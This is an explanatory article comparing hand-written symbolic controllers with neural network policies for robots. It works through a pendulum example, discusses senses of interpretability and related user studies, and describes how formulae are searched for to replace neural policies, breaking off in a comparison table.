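# Transparency of symbolic controllers and neural policies in robotics and locomotion

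## What is a robot control policy, and what do a formula and a neural network do in one?

A robot control policy, or controller, is the rule that turns what a robot observes at each moment into an action, such as the torque of a motor. Engineers have long written such rules by hand as short formulae. Many newer robots, especially legged ones, use neural networks instead. A neural network is a function with thousands of adjustable numbers, which a computer usually tunes by reinforcement learning. The computer lets the robot act, mostly in simulation, scores the result, and adjusts the numbers to raise the score.

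A symbolic controller is a policy written as a short mathematical expression in named observations. A neural policy is one that a trained network computes. Many researchers now try to put learned policies into a form people can read, under the name of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Nearly ninety of them build readable policies, mostly as decision trees, graphs, sets of rules or hierarchies of skills, and only six write the policy as an equation. The work on walking robots is more recent. Some of it uses distillation, which means fitting a simpler policy to imitate a trained one. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, believed they were the first to distil learned walking policies into formulae and two other readable forms.

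### A pendulum to hold upright

The usual first example is a pendulum, partly because it is small and partly because most robot arms with several links move as a set of coupled pendula, as Tedrake (2024) points out in *Underactuated Robotics*. The version here is *Pendulum*, a standard test task in the public software library Gymnasium. A weak motor turns a rod that pivots at one end, and the goal is to get the rod upright and keep it there.

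The *state* is everything needed to predict what the rod does next, here its angle θ (in radians, zero when upright) and its angular velocity ω. The *observation* is what the policy receives, here cos θ, sin θ and ω. These carry the same information as the state, but a real robot often observes only part of its state. The *action* is the motor's torque u, which is limited to 2 newton-metres in either direction.

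The *dynamics* are the law that yields the next state from the present state and the action. Moens, in *Pendulum*, a programming tutorial that rebuilds the task from scratch, writes them out. With a rod of mass 1 and length 1, gravity of 10 and a time step of 0.05 seconds, they reduce to:

ω′ = ω + 0.05 · (15 sin θ + 3u)

θ′ = θ + 0.05 · ω′

The term 15 sin θ is gravity tipping the rod over, and 3u is the motor. At full torque the motor contributes 6, while gravity contributes up to 15 when the rod is horizontal, so the motor cannot lift a hanging rod straight to the top and has to swing it back and forth first.

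The *reward* is a score for each step:

r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

The best possible reward per step is zero, for a rod that stands still and upright without torque, and the worst is about −16.3. An *episode* is one run of the task, here 200 steps (ten seconds) starting from a random angle. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode and is the usual score of a learned policy. A rod that hangs motionless with the motor off for a whole episode earns about −9.87 per step, for a return of about −1,974.

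### The same task in a formula and in a network

Here is a symbolic controller that balances this pendulum:

u = −8 sin θ − 2ω

Both constants come from a short hand calculation. The motor contributes 3u to the dynamics, so the 8 becomes 24, which outweighs gravity's 15. The 2 resists motion and is just large enough that a leaning rod returns to upright without swinging past it.

Moens's tutorial uses a neural policy for the same pendulum. Three observations go in. The first layer forms 64 weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each, and passes each result through tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two more layers do the same to the 64 numbers they receive, and a last weighted sum gives the torque. On one line, with o for the observations, W for the tables of weights and b for the added constants:

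u = W₄ tanh(W₃ tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁o + b₁) + b₂) + b₃) + b₄

The network is also a mathematical formula, but a single letter in it can stand for thousands of numbers. W₂ alone stands for 4,096. The four layers hold 256, 4,160, 4,160 and 65 constants, and the table compares the network's totals with the formula's.

| Per decision | Formula | Moens's network |
|---|---|---|
| Observations it uses | 2 | 3 |
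| Adjustable constants | 2 | 8,641 |
| Multiplications | 2 | 8,448 |
| Additions and subtractions | 1 | 8,448 |
| Tanh evaluations | 0 | 192 |
| All operations | 3 | 17,088 |

This comparison is only of size. The formula only balances a rod that is already near the top, whereas the network's task includes swinging the rod up from any starting angle. The tutorial's short demonstration run does not solve that task, since the average reward per step is still about −5.7 at the end, and Moens notes that proper training takes twenty times as long. Still, the gap in size is typical of the contrast people draw between the two kinds of policy. The abstract of *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) contrasts "short symbolic expressions" with networks that have "thousands of composed non-linear operators".

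### The closed loop

A policy never acts alone. Its torque changes the rod's motion, the motion changes the next observation, and the next observation changes the torque. Engineers call the controller and the body it drives, taken as one system, the *closed loop*. If s is the state, π the policy and f the dynamics, then (for a policy that observes the full state) the closed loop is

s′ = f(s, π(s))

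and running it means applying this rule again and again. Putting the balancing formula into the pendulum's dynamics shows what happens. The bracket 15 sin θ + 3u becomes 15 sin θ − 24 sin θ − 6ω, or −9 sin θ − 6ω. Gravity's tipping term has changed sign, and near the top the rod now moves like a weight on a damped spring.

A few steps can be worked out by hand. If the rod starts at rest, leaning by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the formula gives a torque of −0.80. The angular velocity becomes −0.045, and the lean shrinks to 0.0978. At the next step the torque is weaker, at −0.69, because the rod is already moving back toward upright, and the lean shrinks to 0.0940. After the first few steps the lean shrinks by about a tenth at each step, and the return over the whole episode is roughly −0.1.

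This result depends on both f and π. If the rod is twice as long with the same mass, gravity's term falls to 7.5 sin θ, but the motor's effect falls proportionally more, to 0.75u. With the same formula, the bracket becomes 1.5 sin θ − 1.5ω. The tipping term is positive again, so the rod slowly falls over.

An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop does not leave once it is exactly there. With the motor off, the pendulum has two equilibria, hanging and upright, as course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show. They differ in how the pendulum moves when it starts nearby. Tedrake (2009, *The Simple Pendulum*) calls an equilibrium unstable if the system moves away from it after starting slightly to one side, and locally stable if it moves back. The upright equilibrium is unstable without a motor because the slightest lean grows. Under the balancing formula, the upright state is still an equilibrium,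 but it is stable.

Stability of this kind covers only small disturbances. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system settles into that equilibrium. For the balancing formula, the motor's limited strength sets the edge of the basin. When the rod starts at rest and leaning by 20 degrees, the gravity term is about 5.1, the motor can supply 6, and the rod comes back. At 30 degrees the gravity term is 7.5 and the rod falls. The dividing angle for a rod at rest is 23.6 degrees, where the two are equal. The basin is also limited in speed. A rod that starts exactly upright returns if it is moving at 1.5 radians per second, but not at 2.

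A walking robot is never still, so walking has no equilibrium of this sort. A steady gait is instead a *periodic orbit*, a motion that repeats itself exactly. After one full stride, the joints, the tilt of the trunk and all the velocities return to their starting values, and only the robot's position on the ground has changed. An orbit can also be stable or unstable, and has its own basin of attraction. Researchers usually study an orbit by taking one snapshot per stride, say when the left foot lands, and asking how each snapshot follows from the one before. The rule that takes one snapshot to the next is called a Poincaré map. A steady gait gives the same snapshot every stride, so it is an equilibrium of this map. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare finds the gaits of simple walking models this way. If the robot is shoved and the snapshots drift back to their old values over the next few strides,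 the gait is stable. If they drift further from those values, the robot changes its gait or falls.

### The control stack of a learned walking robot

A four-legged robot such as the Unitree A1, which Acero and Li used in simulation, has three motors in each leg (hip, thigh and calf), compared with one for the pendulum. Its policy typically takes in the positions and velocities of the joints, the orientation and velocity of the trunk, the operator's commanded speed, and the policy's own previous action. Sensors don't measure some of these directly, so Acero and Li's setup uses a second learned model to estimate the trunk's velocity and the contact forces at the feet. Some policies also take in a map of the surrounding ground. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the four-legged ANYmal-D a grid of 26 by 16 terrain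 points around its body, each with three coordinates, which adds 1,248 numbers to the readings from the body.

The network that processes all this is usually shallow. According to Acero and Li, locomotion policies have two to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The reward used to train it is more complex than the pendulum's. He et al. summed 14 weighted terms for ANYmal-D and 16 for the humanoid GR-1, including rewards for matching the commanded speed and penalties for slipping feet, high joint torques and abrupt changes of action.

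What comes out is, as a rule, not a torque. The network issues a target position for each joint, 12 of them for ANYmal-D and 23 for GR-1. On the A1 it does so 50 times a second. Beneath it a much simpler controller works on every joint at a higher rate, turning the target into a torque:

torque = P · (target − position) − D · velocity

This is *PD control*, short for proportional-derivative. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that resists motion. Acero and Li set P to 20 and D to 0.5. A joint at rest 0.1 radians short of its target receives a torque of 2 newton-metres. If the joint is at the same position but moving towards the target at 4 radians per second, the torque is zero because the two terms cancel. The pendulum's balancing formula has nearly the same form, with P = 8, D = 2 and a target of zero, because sin θ and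 θ are almost equal for small angles.

So a robot with a "neural" controller has a readable formula at its lowest level, with two constants per joint. The formula also responds fastest. The target stays fixed for the 20 milliseconds between network outputs, so if a foot hits a stone in that time, the formula's spring and damper terms alone determine how the leg gives way. Only the network determines where the leg should go, and it is the part that researchers try to replace, explain or verify.

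### Why people want to read a controller

People give several reasons for wanting this. The first is safety, since anyone standing next to a heavy machine would like to know beforehand what it will do in a situation that nobody tested. A related reason is certification. Acero and Li write that networks, being black boxes, are arguably unsuitable for safety-critical or consumer-facing uses, particularly where an authority has to certify the system's behaviour. A formula is also easier to repair. If the balanced pendulum overshoots, an engineer can raise the 2 in its formula and know roughly what will follow, whereas none of the 8,641 numbers in the network stands for damping, and the normal remedy is to train it again. The last reason is hardware. A legged robot has to carry its own sensors, motors and power supply, as Tedrake notes, and a formula with three operations runs on almost any chip.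 How much this matters depends on the network. At a walking robot's rate of 50 decisions a second, Moens's network would need fewer than a million operations a second, which is little. He and colleagues ran ANYmal-D's policy on a single laptop-class processor, with a separate onboard computer to build the terrain map.

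## When is a controller transparent enough to reason about?

An inspector certifying a walking robot, an engineer repairing it and a passer-by avoiding its legs need to know different things about its controller. Researchers who call a policy interpretable often don't say which of these needs they have in mind. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that the word had no agreed meaning in the literature, and distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. Later surveys have mostly kept these terms, which also apply to controllers, though with one large gap.

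### Three senses of transparency

*Simulatability* is a person's ability to work out a model's output by hand from its input. Lipton's version requires the person to step through every calculation in a reasonable time, given the input and the model's constants. The balancing formula for the pendulum, u = −8 sin θ − 2ω, meets this standard because anyone with a calculator can find the torque in a few seconds. Moens's network for the same pendulum needs 17,088 operations to produce one torque. At five seconds per operation, a person would need almost 24 hours without a break to calculate it, and more than six months for an episode of 200 decisions.

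*Decomposability* means that each input, constant and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The balancing formula, with its spring and damper terms, has this property, and decision trees can have it too. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, usually on one observation each, that ends in a *leaf*, which holds the action. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained trees with a small formula in each leaf, including one that lands a simulated spacecraft. One path through that tree uses only quantities that a pilot would recognise. It applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the angular velocity is above zero. The main engine's action is then 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines' action is 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5.

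Lipton warns that a constant can look more meaningful than it is. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Something similar can happen with the pendulum. Late in its return to upright, the rod's angular velocity is about −2.27 times its lean, so the balancing formula gives a torque of about −3.45 sin θ. Someone who recorded only those moments and fitted a formula without the velocity would get a constant of 3.45, and might conclude that the controller's spring is less than half as stiff as it is.

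*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that produced the model. Lipton's example is the linear model, whose training provably converges to a unique solution, whereas nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning will work on a new problem. The balancing formula also has this transparency, because its two constants came from a hand calculation that anyone can repeat for a different rod. A formula found by random computer search may lack it, because the search can return a different formula on each run. Even if the result is short and readable, nobody may know why the search ended there.

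Later papers have defined this last sense more loosely. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) takes it to mean understanding the steps by which the model produces its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that the mathematical process from input to output be fully open to scrutiny. Moens's network would seem to qualify on this reading, because it fits on one line and anyone can inspect its constants, so the term would exclude very little. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not hold on Lipton's definitions, because a short formula over meaningless inputs is simulatable but not decomposable, since nobody can explain its parts.

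### Five questions about a controller

All three senses describe a model on its own. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, where a model turns an input into a prediction, and he deliberately left reinforcement learning aside. He mentions that using a model can change its surroundings and so spoil its later predictions, but he treats this as a special difficulty of some applications. A controller always runs in a closed loop, so its actions normally change its surroundings. A person may therefore want to know at least five things, and the table gives the answers for the balanced pendulum.

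| Question | Needed besides the formula | Answer for the balancing formula |
|---|---|---|
| What action comes out here? | The current observations | −0.80 newton-metres, for a rod at rest that leans by 0.1 radians |
| What does each term do? | The physical meaning of the observations | One term is a spring towards upright, the other a damper |
| What will the robot do next? | The dynamics | The rod returns to upright |
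| Where will it fail? | The dynamics, the motor's limit and a search over starting states | From rest, at any lean beyond 23.6 degrees |
| What should change to mend it? | The dynamics and a diagnosis of the fault | For a rod twice as long, raise the 8 above 10 |

The repair in the last row follows from the dynamics of the longer rod. The constant on sin θ has to exceed 10, which is gravity's 7.5 divided by the motor's 0.75. Even then, the motor can contribute at most 1.5, so a rod at rest that leans by more than 11.5 degrees will still fall. No choice of constants changes that limit, so an engineer who looked only at the formula could spend a long time adjusting them when the robot needs a stronger motor.

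Simulatability means a person can work out the controller's action, and decomposability means they can understand its individual terms. Neither covers what the robot will do next, where it will fail or how to fix it, because these depend on the closed loop. Saulières makes a related distinction between methods that explain a single action, a particular sequence of interactions and the whole policy.

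A policy's actions can be easy to understand even when the robot's resulting behaviour is not. The formula from the recordings above, u = −3.45 sin θ, has one constant and is even easier to work out by hand than the balancing formula. Late in the rod's return, the two produce almost the same torque. But 3 times 3.45 is 10.35, which is less than gravity's 15, so under this formula a rod that starts at rest with a lean of 0.1 radians falls past the horizontal in under two seconds. The constant on sin θ has to be greater than 5 for the rod to stay up, and that threshold depends on the rod and the motor and appears in neither formula.

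The same is true of the spacecraft tree, which handles a less artificial task. A reader can follow each path and compute both engine settings, but can't tell from the tree whether the craft will land. Paleja and colleagues count a return above 200 as a success, and their trees of this design (eight leaves, one observation in each leaf formula) averaged 190.

Engineers can often predict the behaviour of a controller whose computation they can't follow. Nobody can work out the output of a walking robot's neural policy by hand, but an engineer who has watched it in thousands of simulated episodes may predict quite well what the robot will do on flat ground. This knowledge comes from experience and may not extend to ground that the simulation didn't include.

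### What size measures miss

Papers on readable policies usually support the claim of readability with a measure of size. For formulae, this is often the number of *tokens*, where each constant, variable and operator counts as one. For networks it is the number of parameters (adjustable constants), and for trees it is the number of leaves or the *depth*, the largest number of tests between the top of the tree and a leaf. These numbers are easy to compute, but they give odd results on some fairly ordinary controllers.

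The balancing formula has eight tokens and two constants, so it scores well on any of these measures. The formula that lets the rod fall has four tokens and one constant, and scores better. This is fine if one only wants to compute the torque, but it becomes a problem when a paper presents a low token count as evidence that the controller is safe or well understood.

A formula of 90 tokens contains roughly 45 operations, so a person can evaluate it by hand in about four minutes. How well they can understand it depends on its structure. A sum of 22 products, each of a constant and an observation, has 87 tokens, and a reader can consider the terms one at a time. If the same number of tokens forms sines of products of exponentials, with each observation in several places, the reader can't describe what each part does separately. A four-legged robot with 12 joints needs an action for each joint,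 so a controller with one such formula per joint has more than a thousand tokens.

A person can work out a decision tree's action for one state without understanding the whole tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has a depth of ten, so finding the action takes ten yes-or-no questions, but the whole tree contains 1,023 tests. With a single fixed output in each leaf, it has 3,070 parameters by Paleja and colleagues' way of counting, more than a third as many as Moens's network. Lipton divides simulatability into the effort of computing one output and the effort of taking in the whole model, and he concludes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* likewise notes that a reader cannot follow a very large number of simple rules. Controllers are harder still to understand because the rod moves at every step and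 its new state may fall in a different leaf, so the path for the present state reveals little about the next second.

The last hard case is a short formula over observations that have no physical meaning, such as u = 2.1z₃ − 0.7z₁₇, where the z's are numbers that a neural network extracts from a camera image. The formula has seven tokens, but that count leaves out the network that produces its inputs. Lipton excludes such models from decomposability because their inputs are anonymous. A milder version occurs on walking robots, where a formula may contain a clearly named variable, such as the trunk velocity in Acero and Li's setup, whose value is the output of a network.

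A neural network can also produce the controller's output. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, built agents for the submarine game Seaquest in which readable rules choose among neural skills, for instance surfacing when oxygen is low. An earlier system, whose rules chose each elementary action, needed 16 rules with 46 conditions and an average of 23.56 checks per decision. The new agents need two to four rules, three or four conditions and at most three checks. Emunds and colleagues note that these figures cover only the rules, that the skills remain neural, and that a user study is still to come. The choice of skill is easier to read, but a reader still can't tell how the submarine will move once the rules have chosen one.

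### Measuring simulatability without people

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use proxies. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use a computed proxy for each of the two sides of Lipton's simulatability. They measure the time a policy takes to produce one action to estimate the effort of working out an action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it.

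Raw running times would be misleading, since software may compute a whole network layer in one fast operation but go through a tree test by test. Kohler and colleagues therefore first "unfold" each policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that runs one small step at a time. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind scored nearly the same even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

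They applied the method to about 40,000 small policies distilled from neural policies for simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The small policies were linear formulae, trees of 4 to 128 nodes, trees whose tests use weighted sums of observations, and small networks. Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by running time, but a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The best compromise between simplicity and return also varied with the task. It was a network for the spacecraft task Lunar Lander and a tree for Pong.

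Kohler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict the proxy scores from properties of each task. The number of observations was the most important predictor, with 81 per cent of the total importance for running time and 36 per cent for size. Some fairly simple policies solved a simulated robot running task with 17 observations, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. This is discouraging for walking robots like ANYmal-D, whose terrain map alone is about seven times as large.

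Kohler and colleagues support the proxies by pointing out their agreement with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The agreement is partial, because the size proxy doesn't always favour trees. Neither proxy accounts for what a policy's inputs mean. If someone replaced the pendulum's lean and velocity with two unlabelled network outputs, the balancing formula would take the same time to run and as many bytes to store. The proxies are therefore a reasonable estimate of the effort of reading a policy, but they don't measure whether the reader has understood anything about the robot.

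### What people can do with a readable model

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey to test directly how well people understand formulae. It measured simulatability by the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. The paper notes that no standard protocol exists for measuring either. The questions are good tests of whether a reader can tell what the action is and what a term does, but they concern the formula alone, without a body for it to control.

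Paleja and colleagues ran a user study on controllers themselves, through an online survey of 34 people. The policies drove a simulated car in traffic. Each participant saw a policy as a tree, as a paragraph of text with the same rules as a tree, and as a neural network. Participants had to calculate the car's acceleration and lane change from given observations three times for each form, giving six answers per form.

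Participants got more answers right with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the forms were equally easy). They were faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001 for each). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly.

Two of the study's other hypotheses failed. Practice did not help, and participants were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they tired or because the early questions were easier. A picture of the traffic situation did not help either, and scores were slightly lower with it. Participants were quicker with the tree, but they only had to compute a policy's output, not predict where the car would go or spot a policy that would cause a crash. Paleja and colleagues say that the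 relationship between interpretability, the depth of a tree and the number of observations in its leaves is unclear, and that a continuous output such as a steering angle may mean little to an end user.

The largest experiments asked people to catch errors, although not with a robot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw it as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

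In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the transparent two-feature model guessed its predictions best, by a wide margin (p < 0.001). But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), although on average participants would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model.

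The result least favorable to transparency came from the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who saw the model as a black box (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

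In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the clear model no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed coefficients had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that guessing the model's output had anchored their final estimates. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped that guess and tested the distraction explanation. Without a warning, people with the clear model again corrected the error less (p < 0.001). When a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, the difference between the clear and black-box models was no longer significant.

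Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the misleading apartments because they could read the coefficients and see that the model overvalued bathrooms. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. So the same transparency helped an analyst who had time to think about where the model would fail, but hindered a user who had to judge one case after another. The result is therefore not evidence against readable models in general. In robotics, the analyst resembles an engineer studying a formula at a desk, and the user resembles an operator watching the robot with the formula on a screen. Nobody in these experiments controlled a machine, though, and the researchers caution that results may differ with other models, tasks and kinds of user.

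There is less evidence on whether people can repair a readable policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that people can explain and edit the tree programs that its method distils from neural policies. *InterPReT* (2026) describes an in-person study in which 34 people without much technical background taught a policy to drive a simulated racing car. One group gave both instructions and demonstrations, and the other gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. The score was the car's effective average speed. This teaching task is closer to repair than anything in the apartment experiments. However, the groups differed both in what they could tell the system and in the kind of policy it trained, so a faster car would not show that people had read and understood the policy.

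### The case for readable models, and the reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, rather than explain black boxes afterwards, which she says is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This rule would rarely if ever allow black boxes.

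Paleja and colleagues apply the argument to driving. An explanation of a neural policy may be wrong, or right only near the state it was made for, which isn't enough for avoiding collisions. With a tree or a formula, the engineer reads the same controller that runs the car. This seems to be the strongest point in favour of symbolic controllers, and the user studies don't weaken it, because it doesn't depend on how well the average person can read a controller.

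Reasoning about a controller depends on its model being readable in practice, and many authors take that for granted. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) calls decision trees inherently transparent and illustrates this with a tree that approves or refuses credit after at most three tests, on an existing loan, the bank balance and the applicant's age. Few people would dispute that this tree is readable, but Lipton objects to generalizing from such an example to trees as a class. He denies that linear models, rule systems or trees are intrinsically interpretable.

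Kohler and colleagues make a similar complaint about reinforcement learning. They write that some papers claim interpretability without trying to evaluate it. Others count all the nodes in a tree, although a person working out one action visits only a few of them. Still others compare how long it takes to verify a tree and a network, but use different software for each.

Rudin's rule also needs some adapting before it applies to a robot. "Similar accuracy" has a fairly clear meaning for a model that predicts who will repay a loan. For a controller, the nearest equivalent is a similar return, but two policies with the same average return can fail in different places. An engineer who replaced a network on these grounds could check the new controller's every action by hand, but would still have to study the closed-loop system to learn when the robot falls.

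## How are formulae found that can replace a neural policy?

The balancing formula for the pendulum was calculated by hand, which works for one joint with known dynamics. For BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot with four motors and 24 observations, nobody knows in advance what a good formula looks like, so researchers search for one by computer. Most of the search methods grew out of *symbolic regression*, which looks for a mathematical expression that fits a set of data without assuming the expression's form. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) contrasts this with polynomial regression, which restricts the model to a fixed class of functions.

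### The size of the search

A computer stores a formula as an *expression tree*, with an operator or function at each branching point and an observation or constant at each end. Unlike a decision tree, it contains no tests. In u = −8 sin θ − 2ω, the minus sign in the middle sits at the top of the tree. The product of −8 and sin θ hangs from its left side, and the product of 2 and ω from its right. Reading from the top, and finishing each left side before starting the right, gives the formula's eight tokens in a row:

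−, ×, −8, sin, θ, ×, 2, ω

The row needs no brackets because each operator takes a fixed number of arguments. For the same reason, a program that writes the row one token at a time can detect when the formula is complete, which is when no empty places remain. It starts with one empty place. The minus sign fills that place and opens two more, the × fills one of those and opens another two, and so on until ω fills the last.

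Searching for a formula therefore means choosing a row of tokens, and the number of possible rows grows very fast with length. With the four arithmetic operators, four functions (sine, cosine, exponential and logarithm), three observations, and one token that stands for any constant, there are 128 formulae of three tokens, 8.3 million of eight tokens and 97 billion of twelve. With BipedalWalker's 24 observations in place of three, there are about 900 trillion formulae of twelve tokens for each motor. These counts include many formulae that are the same function written differently, such as θ + ω and ω + θ, but they leave out the choice of a numerical value for each constant.

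Nobody can try every possible formula, since each trial means running a simulated robot for at least one episode. The usual way of training a network doesn't carry over directly either, because it relies on changing weights by tiny amounts to improve the score, and a sine can't be changed into a cosine gradually when the formula must use one or the other.

### Copying the network's actions

An obvious way to replace a good neural policy is to record what it does and fit a formula to the recording. Landajuela and colleagues tried this as a baseline in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*. *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and reprints the scores. Landajuela's team took data from the best trained network for each task, ran a symbolic regression program ten times for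 each motor, and kept the expression with the lowest mean squared error.

Most of the resulting controllers were useless. On Pendulum, the fitted formula had an average return of −1,206.9, a loss of about six points per step, so the pendulum can't have spent much of the episode upright. A formula that the same team found by scoring candidates on their return reached −155.4. On BipedalWalker, the fitted formula scored −110.8 and the formula found by return scored 311.8. BipedalWalker deducts 100 points for a fall, so a score of −110.8 suggests that the robot falls without getting anywhere. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward, the fitted formula scored 47 and the other scored 2,122.

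One problem is that a formula with a low fitting error can still fail to balance the pendulum. In recordings from late in the rod's recovery to upright, u = −3.45 sin θ matches the balancing formula's torque almost exactly, but the rod falls when this formula controls it. Doubling both constants in the balancing formula gives u = −16 sin θ − 4ω. Its torque is twice the balancing formula's at every recorded moment, so its fitting error is far larger. But it holds the rod up, and from a lean of 0.1 radians its return is about −0.07, slightly better than the balancing formula's −0.1. A program that chose between the two by their error on those recordings would choose the one that lets the rod fall.

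The closed loop makes this worse. A small error in one action puts the robot in a slightly different state from any that the network visited. The recording contains little or nothing about that state, so the next error is likely to be larger. In ordinary regression, a poor prediction at one data point does not affect the others. Even there, according to *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026), expressions with the wrong structure can fit the data closely if they are flexible enough.

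Fitting worked only on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The fitted formula scored 95.2, higher than six of the seven neural policies in Guo and colleagues' comparison. This is probably because nothing in the task can fall over, so a slightly wrong push only delays the car briefly before it can try again.

A known remedy for the missing states is to run the simpler policy, record what the network would do in the states reached, add these examples to the data and fit again. This helps, but not always enough. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into decision trees using what they describe as a version of this procedure. On *Pendulum*, the networks scored −191 and the best of the distilled trees scored −854.

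### Deep symbolic policy

The alternative is to drop the recording and judge each formula by how the robot behaves under its control. Landajuela and colleagues call their method *deep symbolic policy*. It uses a neural network only to write formulae, so the network has no part in the finished controller. The network is recurrent. It writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. For every empty place in the formula, the network gives each available token a probability, and the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities. Once the formula is complete, the computer runs it as a controller in the simulator and uses the average return as its score.

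The network then learns from a batch of scored formulae. An ordinary reinforcement learning update would raise the average score of everything it writes, but an engineer will keep only one formula and doesn't care about the average. Suppose that one setting of the network always writes formulae with a return of 500, while another mostly writes failures and reaches 1,000 once in a hundred tries. The ordinary update favours the first setting, although the second one is more useful. Landajuela and colleagues therefore use a *risk-seeking* update. Let τ be a formula, R(τ) its return, p(τ) the probability that the network writes it, and R* the return that only the best few per cent of the batch reach. Each update moves the network's weights in the direction of

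the average of (R(τ) − R*) · ∇ log p(τ), over the formulae with R(τ) ≥ R*

where ∇ log p(τ) is the change of weights that makes τ more probable. The best formulae become more likely in proportion to how far they clear the bar, and the rest have no influence. A search like this can settle too early on variations of one decent formula. Two further techniques in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* counter that. One builds on entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens varied, and the other on the probabilities with which the network starts.

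According to Guo and colleagues, deep symbolic policy first trains the network and then tunes the constants with numerical methods such as Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose which values to try next. A formula of the right form may therefore score badly because its constants are poor, and be discarded before they are tuned. Researchers who fit a formula to fixed data can avoid this. *Data-driven Symbolic Closure for Turbulence Modeling in the Lattice Boltzmann Framework* (2026) describes a search with the same kind of recurrent network and risk-seeking update, in which the computer sets each formula's constants to their best values before scoring it. But with a robot, testing each value of a constant requires more episodes.

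Robots with several motors need one more step. Choosing four twelve-token formulae for BipedalWalker at once would mean searching around 10⁵⁹ combinations. Landajuela and colleagues avoid this with *anchoring*. They start with a trained neural policy, the anchor, and search for a formula for the first motor while the network controls the other three. Then they fix that formula and search for the second one while the network controls the remaining two motors. After the fourth search, formulae control all four motors. Each formula is scored by the return of the whole robot, not by how closely it matches the network's actions, although their abstract calls the method distillation. A formula can therefore differ from the network where it can do so without lowering the return, and later formulae can make up for faults in earlier ones. Guo and colleagues object that the method still needs a trained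 network, which may limit how well the final formulae perform.

### How the formulae compare with networks

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* mainly claims that its formulae had a better average rank over eight tasks than seven reinforcement learning algorithms that train neural policies. The table gives Guo and colleagues' scores for those tasks. They kept the published figures for the fitted formulae and for deep symbolic policy, took the best of three runs for the networks, and added formulae from their own method.

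| Task | Formula fitted to a network's actions | Deep symbolic policy | Guo and colleagues' formulae | Best of seven neural policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MountainCar | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Pendulum | −1,206.9 | −155.4 | −151.7 | −145.5 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 | 9,360 |
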